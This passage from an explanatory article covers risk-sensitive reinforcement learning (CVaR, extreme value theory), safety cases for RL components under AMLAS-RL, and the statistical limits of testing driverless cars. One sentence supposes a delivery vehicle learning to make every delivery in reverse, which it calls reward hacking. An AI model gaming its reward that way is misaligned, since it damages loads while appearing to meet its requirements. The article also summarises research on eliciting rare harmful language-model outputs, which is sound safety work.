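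| CVaR at 0.1% | 1,000 | 2 |

Somebody still has to choose what fraction of missions to count as the worst. A policy that always loses 20 does much better than the first policy on the worst 1% of missions, where the first policy loses 109 on average, but does worse on the worst 10%, where the first policy loses 10.9 on average. As with a penalty weight or a cost limit, the choice depends on how much ordinary performance people would give up to avoid a disaster.

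### Why the best action depends on past losses

Standard reinforcement learning can calculate values backwards from the end of a task. The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the average value of the states that may follow, because averaging these averages gives the overall average. CVaR cannot be calculated this way, because the worst missions overall need not contain the worst outcome of each step.

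Suppose a designer wants to minimise the average loss over the worst 10% of missions. In the first half of a mission, the robot loses 20 with 5% probability and otherwise loses nothing. Either way, it arrives at the same spot and chooses between a careful route, where it always loses 2, and a quick route, where it loses 10 with 10% probability and otherwise loses nothing.

After a loss of 20, the mission is certain to be among the worst 10% of missions, so only the average further loss matters. The quick route is then better because its average further loss is 1, compared with 2 for the careful route. If the mission starts without a loss, the careful route is better because the quick route would add losses of 10 to the worst 10%.

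| Rule for choosing the route | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|
| Always quick | 15.5 |
| Always careful | 12 |
| Careful after a clean start, quick after a loss | 11.5 |

A policy that receives only the robot's position cannot follow the best rule. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a single Markovian reward cannot, in general, express risk aversion. The best rule may also surprise people who expect a robot to be more careful after an accident.

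Some methods restore the recursion by applying CVaR at every step. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, object that this may not measure the worst total outcomes and often makes policies too cautious. In the example, such a method would choose the careful route every time. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead measures the worst single periods of a system in steady operation. That suits a machine that runs indefinitely, but it would not pick out a long run of moderate losses.

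To keep the CVaR of the whole mission, designers can add a running budget to the state. They start from an equivalent formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}=\min_{b}\left\{b+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(L-b,\,0)\bigr]\right\}$$

For a fixed budget $b$, the policy affects only the expected overshoot, the amount by which the total loss exceeds $b$. If the state includes the remaining budget, the agent can minimise this overshoot by ordinary methods, and the designer then searches for the best starting budget. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) tracks rewards in the same way, subtracting each one from a target return.

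The best starting budget in the example is 2. If there is no initial loss, the careful route uses up exactly this budget, while the quick route could exceed it by 8. After an initial loss of 20, the budget falls to −18. Every further unit of loss then adds to the overshoot, so the quick route is better because its average loss is lower.

Muni and colleagues trace this method to work by Bäuerle and Ott in 2011 and point out that the agent receives no signal until the mission ends, so it is hard to learn which action caused the loss. Muni and colleagues instead penalize each step by the overshoot it adds, so the robot receives a penalty of 18 as soon as it loses 20. The total penalty over the mission is unchanged.

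They tested this on a simulated robot crossing rough terrain, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater. The program divided the budget into about 5,000 levels and learned a policy for all of them in one run. Across ten runs, the policies entered fewer craters as the chosen fraction shrank from 100% to 1%. At a fraction between 50% and 60%, the robot began taking a longer route instead of a corridor beside the craters. The experiments used only a small map, so the program could store a value for every combination of position and budget. Larger problems would need a neural network to estimate those values.

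### Learning from a handful of bad missions

A recursive method still requires data on rare losses. Many methods run a batch of episodes, select the worst fraction and adjust the policy to improve the outcomes of such episodes. If each batch has 20 episodes and the method selects the worst 10%, each adjustment depends on two episodes. In the 1,000-mission example, about 82% of such batches would contain no loss.

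Luo and Delage describe two further problems. The method discards successful episodes, so the agent learns nothing from them. If the worst episodes all have the same return, the method calculates an adjustment of zero and the agent stops learning.

To fix this, they add a second training signal based on quantiles, the levels below which a given share of returns falls. CVaR is an average of quantiles, so this doesn't change the goal. Unlike CVaR, a quantile can be computed step by step with a recursion that can use every episode.

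They tested the combination with batches of 20 episodes and ten random seeds per task. In a maze, the shortest path crossed a red square with a random reward that averaged −1 and had a standard deviation of 30. The standard CVaR method failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the new one quickly settled on the longer, safer path. In a landing task, landing on the right half of the ground added noise with a standard deviation of 100 to the reward, and only the new method landed on the left almost every time.

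These results show better learning from few episodes, but the danger was not rare. Every visit to the red square and every landing on the right produced a random reward, so an agent that went there soon encountered bad outcomes. A hazard that appears once in 1,000 missions would still be absent from nearly every batch of 20.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use all the episodes in a different way. They estimate the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost and apply Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with that mean and variance:

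$$\Pr(L\ge \mu+\lambda)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\lambda^2}$$

On three benchmark tasks, the method was the only one tested that reliably kept the chance of exceeding the cost limit below the chosen level during training. The inequality gives a conservative bound when the variance is correct. For the policy with the rare disaster, it guarantees only that at most 1% of missions lose 316 or more, although only 1% lose anything. But the variance must be estimated from the same limited data. A test of 100 missions with one loss of 10 and no disaster gives a variance of about 1, when the true figure is about 1,000. The method is therefore most useful when the costs in ordinary episodes indicate how bad the worst episodes might be.

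### Fitting a curve to the largest losses

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, offers a way to estimate losses larger than those in the sample. Analysts choose a high threshold $u$ and fit a curve to the amounts by which losses exceed it. For many distributions, if the threshold is high enough, the chance that a loss above $u$ exceeds it by more than $y$ is approximately

$$\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

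This is the generalised Pareto distribution. Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the excess losses, and the shape $\xi$ sets how slowly the chance of very large ones falls. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, turn the fitted curve into an estimate of CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}\approx u+\frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1+\frac{s^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right],\qquad s=\frac{\Pr(L>u)}{\varepsilon}$$

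Suppose 50 of 1,000 missions lose more than 10, and that they exceed it by 5 on average. The worst 0.1% is a single mission, but the curve is fitted to all 50 large losses. The estimated CVaR at 0.1% is about 35 if $\xi$ is close to zero, and about 62 if $\xi$ is 0.4 and the average excess is the same. Fifty losses give only a rough idea of $\xi$, so the estimate can be far off even when the type of curve is right.

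In *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to training risk-averse agents. Their motivating example is a car that gains reward by speeding and very occasionally crashes on a slippery road. They presented the method's ability to extrapolate to unseen values as one of its advantages.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined it with a cost limit. Their algorithm, EVO, fits the curve to episodes with above-average cost and uses it to calculate a safety margin. The average cost plus this margin must stay within the limit. EVO also replays extreme episodes, including those with unusually high reward, more often.

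Gao and colleagues trained simulated robots on four navigation tasks and four running tasks, with ten million steps, six random seeds and a cost limit of 25 in each. EVO's average cost quickly fell below the limit in the navigation tasks and stayed below it throughout training in the running tasks. Its returns were similar to those of CPO, which exceeded the limit on one of the navigation tasks. EVO had a higher ratio of return to violation rate than the four other methods in seven of the eight tasks, though its lead in the running tasks was often small. When the researchers replaced the fitted margin with a constant one, the robots still stayed within the limit but their returns were lower.

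The training curves show only average costs, and the paper's main guarantee also concerns the expected cost after each policy update. The experiments are good evidence that a margin based on bad episodes helps a robot stay within its cost limit. They are weaker evidence about disasters, because the costs come from familiar events such as speeding or entering a marked area. Gao and colleagues add that the fitted curve may be inaccurate when extreme and normal costs are close together.

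Pérez Mendoza and Godin tested much rarer losses in a financial problem. A trader has sold an option that pays the buyer if a share priced at 100 is above 140 after 63 trading days. The policy, a neural network, decides each day how many shares to hold as protection. The simulated price usually moves gradually but occasionally jumps, typically upwards, which can cause the trader a large loss. One version of the policy learned from the plain average of the worst 0.1% of simulated losses, and the other from the fitted curve.

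They tested both on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1%, measured by what the trader would owe the buyer.

| Trader's loss after hedging | Plain average | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
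| Extreme paths, largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The curve cut the mean loss on extreme paths by more than 40%. Only one path in 1,000 is that extreme, so the improvement changes the overall mean by less than 0.01, too little to notice in an ordinary test. The advantage persisted when the researchers varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000, although more paths did not clearly improve either policy.

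### Where the extrapolation fails

The extreme paths in this test came from the same market model as the training paths. At the study's jump rate, about 2.5% of paths contain a jump, so even the smallest training set had more than 1,200 paths with jumps, which cause the largest losses. The fitted curve was needed only to estimate how bad a jump could be.

A loss is much harder to forecast when its cause differs from those of the losses observed so far. Suppose the nine losses of 10 in the 1,000-mission example are scratches from bumping into furniture, and the loss of 1,000 is a battery fire. If the fire has not happened yet, the sample contains 990 missions without loss and nine scratches. Fitting the simplest curve, with $\xi$ at zero, to the nine scratches gives a CVaR at 0.1% of about 32, but the true value is 1,000. More precise data on scratches would not correct the forecast, because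 the fire has a different cause.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested this weakness in a related method, which scores each test input by how close the system comes to failure, draws a straight line through the highest scores and extends it to rarer inputs. They show that the forecast can be much too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. On toxic prompts from real users, the method underestimated the highest probability of a reply that began with an offensive word for all eleven language models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

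They then trained the systems to fail more predictably. This cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 for an agent in a grid with rare traps, and by a factor of about 60 for a language model instructed to keep a password secret. The training repeatedly splits a large set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part, and penalises errors in forecasting one from the other. It can therefore prepare a system only for rare inputs in that large set. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecast from common inputs alone can be accurate if scores on those inputs carry little information about rare ones.

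Importance sampling lets analysts observe rare events directly instead of extrapolating. They make an event more frequent in simulation, then count each occurrence for less to correct for the added frequency. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applied this to language models by altering their internal weights so that they produced rare outputs more often. The study covered more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in the settings where the researchers could best check it. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous, even in a test.

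Importance sampling can reveal a battery fire that the simulator produces once in a million missions, but not one that the simulator never produces, because reweighting cannot raise a probability of zero. The hedging study is similarly limited because its simulated trader can buy and sell on all 63 days, so neither version of the policy learned anything about a day when the exchange is closed.

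## Testing a trained policy against its safety requirements

Before a trained policy goes into use, its developers usually have to convince somebody else, such as a regulator, that it meets the requirements from the hazard analysis. In the nuclear, rail and aviation industries, engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They divide a broad claim into narrower ones and support each with evidence such as test results. They also list the assumptions and operating conditions on which the claims depend.

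*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. The method is mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples such as photographs of road signs. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning and tries out the result, AMLAS-RL, on a simulated delivery vehicle. The paper presents the requirements, the reward and the test results together, so readers can see where a requirement's meaning changes as it is turned into a test.

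### Three requirements for a vehicle

The vehicle has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and eight unsafe zones, which could stand for radiation or magnetism that damages the goods. All positions are random. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one at every time step, however it moves. Three sets of 16 range sensors detect the goal, the zones and the obstacle, so the policy receives 48 numbers and returns a speed for each of the two wheels.

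Stage 1 of AMLAS-RL defines what the component must do to be safe. From knowledge of the vehicle's job, the team decided that at least 60% of missions should succeed. A HAZOP study, which uses guide words to prompt for departures from normal operation, showed that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones over a mission could put the goods at substantial risk. Collisions matter because people who retrieve a damaged vehicle may get hurt. This led to three requirements:

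1. The vehicle reaches the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6.
2. It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
3. It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

AMLAS assumes that these requirements are correct, and the evidence for them belongs in the safety case for the whole system. The later stages cannot show whether one collision in ten missions is tolerable.

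In Stage 2, the team translates the requirements into terms that machine-learning engineers can use, which can be difficult for a supervised component. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) require a stop-sign detector to reach an average precision of at least 0.90, and the team then has to show that such a detector finds signs reliably and accurately enough for the car. The policy controls all of the delivery vehicle's movements, so Imrie and colleagues kept the three requirements unchanged, but they warned the engineers that the second and third would conflict with reaching the goal.

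Stage 3 normally covers data collection. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by acting, usually in a simulator, so in AMLAS-RL the team instead writes plans for training, internal testing and verification.

### How the requirements enter the reward

In Stage 4, the developers trained the policy with this reward:

$$R_t=\beta\,(D_{t-1}-D_t)-c_t$$

Here $D_t$ is the distance to the goal and $\beta$ weights progress toward it. The cost $c_t$ is 0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The paper lists these costs as −0.1 and −10 and then subtracts them, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. It also calls them penalties, so the costs are evidently meant to be positive.

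This formula omits the 20-step limit, so the twenty-first step in an unsafe zone incurs the same 0.1 penalty as the first. Even if the formula included the limit, the policy couldn't keep to it precisely, because its 48 inputs include neither the time it has already spent in the zones nor the energy it has left. The formula also penalizes a collision as much as 100 steps in a zone, a ratio that does not follow from the requirements.

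The formula also leaves out the energy requirement, since it contains no penalty for running out of energy. Without discounting, the rewards for progress over a mission of $T$ steps add up to $\beta(D_0-D_T)$, whatever route the vehicle takes. A vehicle that stops just short of the goal therefore earns almost as much as one that arrives.

### The test results

The developers tested the trained policy on 1,000 missions with random positions and passed it to a separate verification team for Stage 5. That team ran 500 more random missions and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also used model checking, a mathematical analysis of a simplified version of the vehicle.

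| Measure | Requirement | Internal test | Random verification | Start near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Collided with the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Average time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 on each mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |

(The figure of 7.56% must contain a slip, since it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials.)

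Imrie and colleagues took the internal results as a sign that the policy met its requirements. But in the trials near the obstacle, the policy missed its targets for success and for time in unsafe zones. They advised returning to Stage 3 and reconsidering the plans, and the policy never reached deployment (Stage 6).

In about 32% of the internal trials, the vehicle neither arrived nor collided, which means it ran out of energy. Successful missions took about 89 steps on average, and the stranded vehicles had nearly three times that long. The requirements allow this because together they permit up to 40% of missions to fail without a collision.

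### What the tests measured

The second requirement limits the time in unsafe zones to 20 steps on each mission, but the tests report an average over all missions. If 759 of the 1,000 internal missions had spent 21 steps in the zones and the rest had spent none, the average would be the same 15.94 steps, but about three-quarters of the missions would have broken the limit. The average could also be 15.94 if every mission had stayed within the limit. The developers recorded the time for each trial, so they could have counted the missions that exceeded 20 steps. If they had found none, they could have said with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such missions exceed the limit.

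An average above 20 is more informative, because at least one mission must have exceeded 20. The average of 23.48 near the obstacle therefore proves that the policy broke the requirement as written. This is surprising because those trials tested how the vehicle behaves near the obstacle, and the zones are elsewhere. Imrie and colleagues do not explain the result.

Even a count for each mission could be too low, because counting stops when the vehicle runs out of energy and the trial ends. If that happened inside an unsafe zone, real goods would stay there until somebody fetched the vehicle.

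The success rate raises a different problem. With 602 successes in 1,000 trials, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is

$$0.602\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.602\times0.398}{1000}}$$

or roughly 57% to 63%. The result is compatible with a policy that meets the requirement and with one that misses it. A policy with a true success rate of 59% would score 60% or more in about 27% of such tests. To place the whole interval at or above 60%, the vehicle would have needed at least 630 successes.

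The same caution applies to the failure near the obstacle. With only 250 trials, the interval around 57.6% runs from about 51% to 64%, so the drop from 60.8% could easily be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the first requirement applies to those trials by themselves. Imrie and colleagues treat 60% as a minimum there too, but if few missions start near the obstacle, a vehicle could fall below 60% on those and still succeed on 60% of missions overall.

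The evidence on collisions is better. The interval for the internal test is about 6% to 9%, below the 10% limit. When the vehicle starts near the obstacle, the interval is about 5% to 12%, so those trials do not establish whether it meets the limit.

### Why somebody else should run the final tests

Developers often train several policies and keep the one that scores best, so its score tends to overstate its true success rate. Suppose they train ten policies, each with a true success rate of 58%, and test each on 1,000 separate missions. The chance that at least one scores 60% or more is about two in three. If another team then tests the chosen policy on 1,000 new missions, the policy has only about a one in ten chance of scoring 60% or more.

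Developers who know the final tests can prepare a policy for them, even unintentionally. Paterson and colleagues therefore insist that verification should be independent of development. Training data should cover the operating conditions evenly, but they want verification data to over-represent difficult, realistic cases, and they recommend choosing these with an "adversarial mindset". AMLAS-RL follows this advice and keeps the verification plan from the developers. In the vehicle study, the policy would have passed on all three measures if it had been tested only on random missions. The excess time in unsafe zones appeared only when the verification team chose starts near the obstacle.

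That advantage is partly lost once a policy fails. The developers learn that the policy has trouble when the vehicle starts near the obstacle, and they can add such starts to the training, which may well improve the vehicle. But the verification team then needs new difficult cases, because success on the old ones would no longer show how the policy handles situations its developers had not prepared it for.

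Separate teams can also make the same mistake. Both teams in the vehicle study compared an average with a limit that applies to each mission, and both used the same simulated world.

### What model checking proves

For model checking, the verification team replaced the vehicle and its surroundings with a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to another. Each state records whether the vehicle is travelling, in an unsafe zone, at the goal or in a collision, together with its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team estimated the probabilities from 5,000 more simulated missions. A program called PRISM then calculated the chance of reaching the goal from each state, using the equation

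$$p(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,p(s')$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The value of $p$ is 1 at the goal and 0 after a collision or once the energy has run out. For example, if a state leads to the goal 70% of the time, and otherwise to a state from which half of missions succeed, its value is $0.7+0.3\times0.5=0.85$.

The printed version of this analysis also mixes up two state numbers. It defines state 2 as a collision and state 3 as the goal, so its formulas as written require a collision with a probability of at least 0.6 and reaching the goal with a probability of at most 0.1. The accompanying explanation links the first formula to reaching the goal and the second to collisions, so the two numbers should be swapped.

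PRISM's result is exact for the chain, but it applies to the vehicle only as far as the chain resembles the vehicle's behaviour. The states leave out the vehicle's direction, speed and distance from the goal, so a vehicle driving towards the obstacle can be in the same state as one driving away from it, with the same calculated chance of a collision. Paterson and colleagues include a separate claim in the safety case, with its own evidence, that the formal model is close enough to the component and its environment.

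In this study, the calculation may also add little to the 5,000 missions it is based on. Energy falls by one at each step, so if the chain distinguishes every unit of energy, as its definition suggests, it never returns to an earlier state. Multiplying the number of missions in each state by the observed share that moved to each next state then gives the number of missions in those next states, and repeating this to the end gives the share of the 5,000 missions that succeeded. The 60.4% would then be the result of a larger test, with 3,020 successes and an interval of about 59% to 62%, which still includes rates below the requirement. The average time in unsafe zones would likewise be the ordinary average of those missions.

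Model checking is more useful for questions that a simple count doesn't answer. Imrie and colleagues suggest it could reveal that a policy tends to stay close to objects along a particular route. To check the 20-step limit, the team could add a running count of unsafe steps to the state and calculate the probability that the count exceeds 20.

Other methods analyse the neural network itself. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that can prove that fog below a certain density will not change how a network classifies any image in a chosen set. Such a proof covers only those images and one mathematical description of fog. They add that the proofs require too much computation for many of the networks used in industry.

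### The simulator is also an assumption

Every figure in the vehicle study comes from a simulator, including the probabilities used for model checking. Imrie and colleagues write that the simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, can capture the vehicle and its environment perfectly. That is reasonable only because the vehicle does not exist outside the simulator. For a real vehicle, each result would depend on the assumption that the simulator behaves like the world. A real floor may be slippery, and a real vehicle would need instruments that detect radiation or magnetism at a distance as reliably as the simulated sensors do.

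An inaccurate simulator can affect training and testing in the same way, so good test results do not show that the simulator is accurate. For example, the delivery drone tested with RL-STPA often failed in heavy wind. Senczyszyn (2025) reports in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* that its success rate in such wind rose from 55% to 95% after the team added wind to the training. If the simulator had been unable to produce wind, the team would have trained and tested the drone only in calm air, and no test result could have revealed this weakness.

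A safety case therefore needs evidence about the simulator too. *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a project to train a robot arm to handle objects in sealed boxes that contain radioactive material. It lists two kinds of evidence: how accurate the simulated physics is, and how closely the simulated set-up matches the real one. The team built a test rig with an industrial arm, two cameras and 3D-printed "fuel pellets", and reproduced it in a simulator. The rig also has a makeshift glass wall that can interfere with the cameras' view. A team with such a rig can run the same movements on it and in the simulator and measure how far the results differ, though the rig only approximates a contaminated box.

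The policy can also change when it is installed on a machine. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a small onboard computer that stores a network's weights less precisely than the computer that trained it. They recommend repeating the verification tests on the hardware that will go into service. These repeat tests belong to Stage 6, in which the team tests the component as part of the complete system and logs its errors. For a reinforcement learning policy, Imrie and colleagues want the log to cover whole sequences of actions. For example, their vehicle might learn to make every delivery in reverse, a form of reward hacking that could damage some loads even if the vehicle met all three requirements.

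### A safety case written after development

Developers can also build a safety case for a policy that already exists. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) builds one for the Quanser QCar, a scaled model car. Other researchers had trained the car with reinforcement learning to cross a junction without traffic lights, where it meets up to three other cars that may drive cautiously or aggressively. Sivakumar's hazard analysis produced two safety goals, preventing collisions and preventing unintended acceleration. One resulting requirement was that the car avoid collisions at least 96% of the time.

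Sivakumar used only Stages 1, 2 and 6 of AMLAS, because the developers had already finished data collection, training and testing. The result contains ten of the 34 documents and other items that AMLAS prescribes. All 34 appear in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), in which Borg and colleagues built a safety case for a simulated pedestrian braking system while developing the system.

Without Stage 5, the QCar's safety case includes no new, independent tests. The evidence comes from the developers' own paper, which describes four scenarios in which all the cars crossed safely. If the developers ran each scenario once, four safe crossings are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision rate of up to 53%. Demonstrating a 96% success rate with the same confidence would take at least 74 collision-free crossings that represent the range of traffic the car might meet.

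Setting safety requirements after training costs less and suits the many systems that already exist. Part of Sivakumar's aim was to give other researchers a public example of a safety case, since companies seldom release theirs. But the requirements came too late to influence the reward or the training, and an assessor who already knows the results can set a threshold that the system is sure to meet. Imrie and colleagues fixed the 60% requirement before training began, so their policy could have failed it.

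## Estimating risk from hazards nobody has identified

A safety case like the ones for the delivery vehicle and the QCar covers only the hazards somebody listed. If the delivery vehicle's real workplace had a loading dock with a sheer drop, none of the simulated missions would have included it, and the confidence intervals would have been just as narrow. Engineers can't write a requirement for a hazard they haven't thought of, but they can try to estimate how often such hazards will turn up. Much of the work on this question concerns driverless cars, because a city contains more odd situations than any team can list.

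### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 is an international standard, published in 2022, on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with parts and software that malfunction. ISO 21448 deals with cars that work exactly as their developers built them and are dangerous anyway, for example because the software misreads an unusual scene. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, go through its requirements clause by clause. Developers sort driving scenarios into four areas:

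| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car handles it safely | Area 2: developers know the car may behave dangerously |
| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has considered it, but the car would cope | Area 3: nobody has considered it, and the car may behave dangerously |

Developers reduce the risk in area 2 by changing the car, and the risk in area 3 mainly by searching and testing. An area's size represents how many scenarios it contains, not how risky they are, so a thousand unknown scenarios in which the car brakes a little roughly may matter less than one in which it fails to see a child.

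Under the standard, developers compare the probability of hazardous behaviour in known hazardous scenarios with a target. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they must show by statistical testing that the residual risk meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". Before releasing the first car, they must also set up a process for monitoring cars in use, because hazards they missed may appear later.

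Both kinds of evidence need data on how often scenarios occur and which ones occur together. Suppose it rains hard 5% of the time and 0.1% of roads are flooded at any moment. If the two were independent, a car would encounter both during 0.005% of its driving. But almost all flooding happens during heavy rain, so the true figure is close to 0.1%, about 20 times as high. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only customers' own cars can supply enough representative data of this kind. They were still developing a way to collect and model the data.

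Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing methods do not meet the SOTIF standard's requirements. No automated method covered everything a car might meet. The missing items included gravel, snow, motorbikes, yellow lane markings and a broken bulb in a traffic light. The reviewers identified these gaps from their own knowledge of roads, so their list has the same weakness as any other expert's. They consider complete coverage of the real world infeasible, though a method can cover a restricted set of conditions.

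Optimisation finds scenarios that are dangerous for a particular car, but it tends to settle in one region of the possible scenarios. Combining scenario elements systematically explores more widely but does not target dangerous scenarios. Birkemeyer and colleagues recommend using several methods together. They point out that ISO 21448 suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but none for measuring how many hazardous scenarios exist or how probable they are.

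A car that passes one scenario may still fail a very similar one. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) note in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* that machine-learning systems can behave inconsistently when their inputs barely differ. Passing many test scenarios is therefore weaker evidence about the untested scenarios between them than it would be for a simpler machine.

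### What failure-free testing shows

Testers can estimate risk without listing scenarios by operating the system under realistic conditions and counting failures, whatever their cause. The count includes failures from unknown hazards, provided they occur during the test and somebody notices them.

If a system completes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate $p$ comes from the same equation as for the delivery drone's 20 perfect episodes:

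$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 20 episodes it gives 15% instead of 13.9%, and it becomes more accurate as $n$ grows.

For driving, a mile can serve as a trial. Human drivers in the United States cover about 100 million miles for each fatal event, according to Liu and Feng (2022), in *Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does at least as well, its developers need about 300 million miles without a death. Even a car that is safer than human drivers will often fail such a test:

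| Car's true rate of fatal events | Chance of 300 million miles without one |
|---|---|
| One per 100 million miles | 5% |
| One per 200 million miles | 22% |
| One per 500 million miles | 55% |
| One per billion miles | 74% |

A single death raises the required distance to about 474 million miles. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) suggests testing for three to ten times the expected interval between critical accidents. If that interval is 100 million miles, the upper end is a billion miles, or roughly 25 round trips on every road in the world.

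In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. A common target for such software is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a program meets this target takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than three centuries. Butler and Finelli also argued that the benefit of using several separately written programs to outvote a faulty one depends on the programs failing independently, which nobody can confirm by experiment at such low failure rates.

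Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief about the failure rate with data. If all rates seem equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for $t$ hours without failing has a $t/(t+s)$ chance of surviving another $s$ hours. So after a year without failure, it has only an even chance of getting through the next year. Stronger confidence has to come from something other than the test, such as knowledge of how engineers built the system.

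In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the argument to cars. Using a slightly higher human fatality rate, they calculated that developers would need 275 million failure-free miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Commercial fleets have since grown large enough to cover such distances, but they drive most of those miles after developers have decided to carry passengers. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, call this a cyclic dependency, because only deployment can supply the evidence needed to justify it with high confidence.

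The $3/n$ rule also assumes that the test matches the conditions of use. Suppose a car causes a death once per billion miles on ordinary streets but once per 10 million miles on freeways. Its developers test it for 300 million miles on streets alone. It will probably finish without a death, and the rule then gives an upper bound of one per 100 million miles. If a fifth of its miles in service are on freeways, the actual rate is about one per 48 million miles, twice the upper bound. More miles on streets would lower the bound and move it further from the actual rate.

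Koopman and Wagner warn that driving mostly easy miles can have the same effect. They also warn about changing the software partway through a test, because results from version 1 are weak evidence about version 2 unless the developers can show that the change did not matter. Developers could not afford to repeat hundreds of millions of miles of driving for every update.

### Two worlds with the same number of surprises

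Driving a long way might also help developers find and fix unknown hazards. Koopman describes two cases, one in which this works and one in which it fails almost completely. In both, a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles and its developers test it for a billion miles, so they see about 1,000 surprises.

In the first case there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. The developers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. In the second case there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. The developers see about 1% of them. After they fix everything they saw, the car goes 1.01 million miles between surprises instead of 1 million.

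That figure follows from the chance of missing any particular kind. A kind that occurs on average 0.01 times during the test has a chance of $e^{-0.01}$, or about 99%, of not occurring at all. Around 99,000 kinds therefore remain, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, so together they cause one surprise every 1.01 million miles. To make surprises ten times as rare, the developers would have to drive about 230 billion miles, compared with 230 million in the first case.

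Statisticians call a distribution like the second one heavy-tailed, because so much of its probability lies in events that are individually very rare. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that, with such a distribution, a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe. Koopman puts a question mark beside "heavy tail" when he describes the real world. How closely traffic resembles the second case is an empirical question, and the answer greatly affects what testing can achieve.

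The example also assumes that developers can fix whatever they see. Liu and Feng explain why that may be hard for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Training estimates how a small change in the policy would affect the average result, and most samples of ordinary driving contain almost no information about crashes. If only one sample in a million is informative, then under their assumptions an estimate from all the samples has at least a million times the variance of one that counts only the informative samples. Liu and Feng recommend concentrating training on crashes and near misses, but developers can do that only for events they have recorded or can simulate.

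### Estimating the chance of something new

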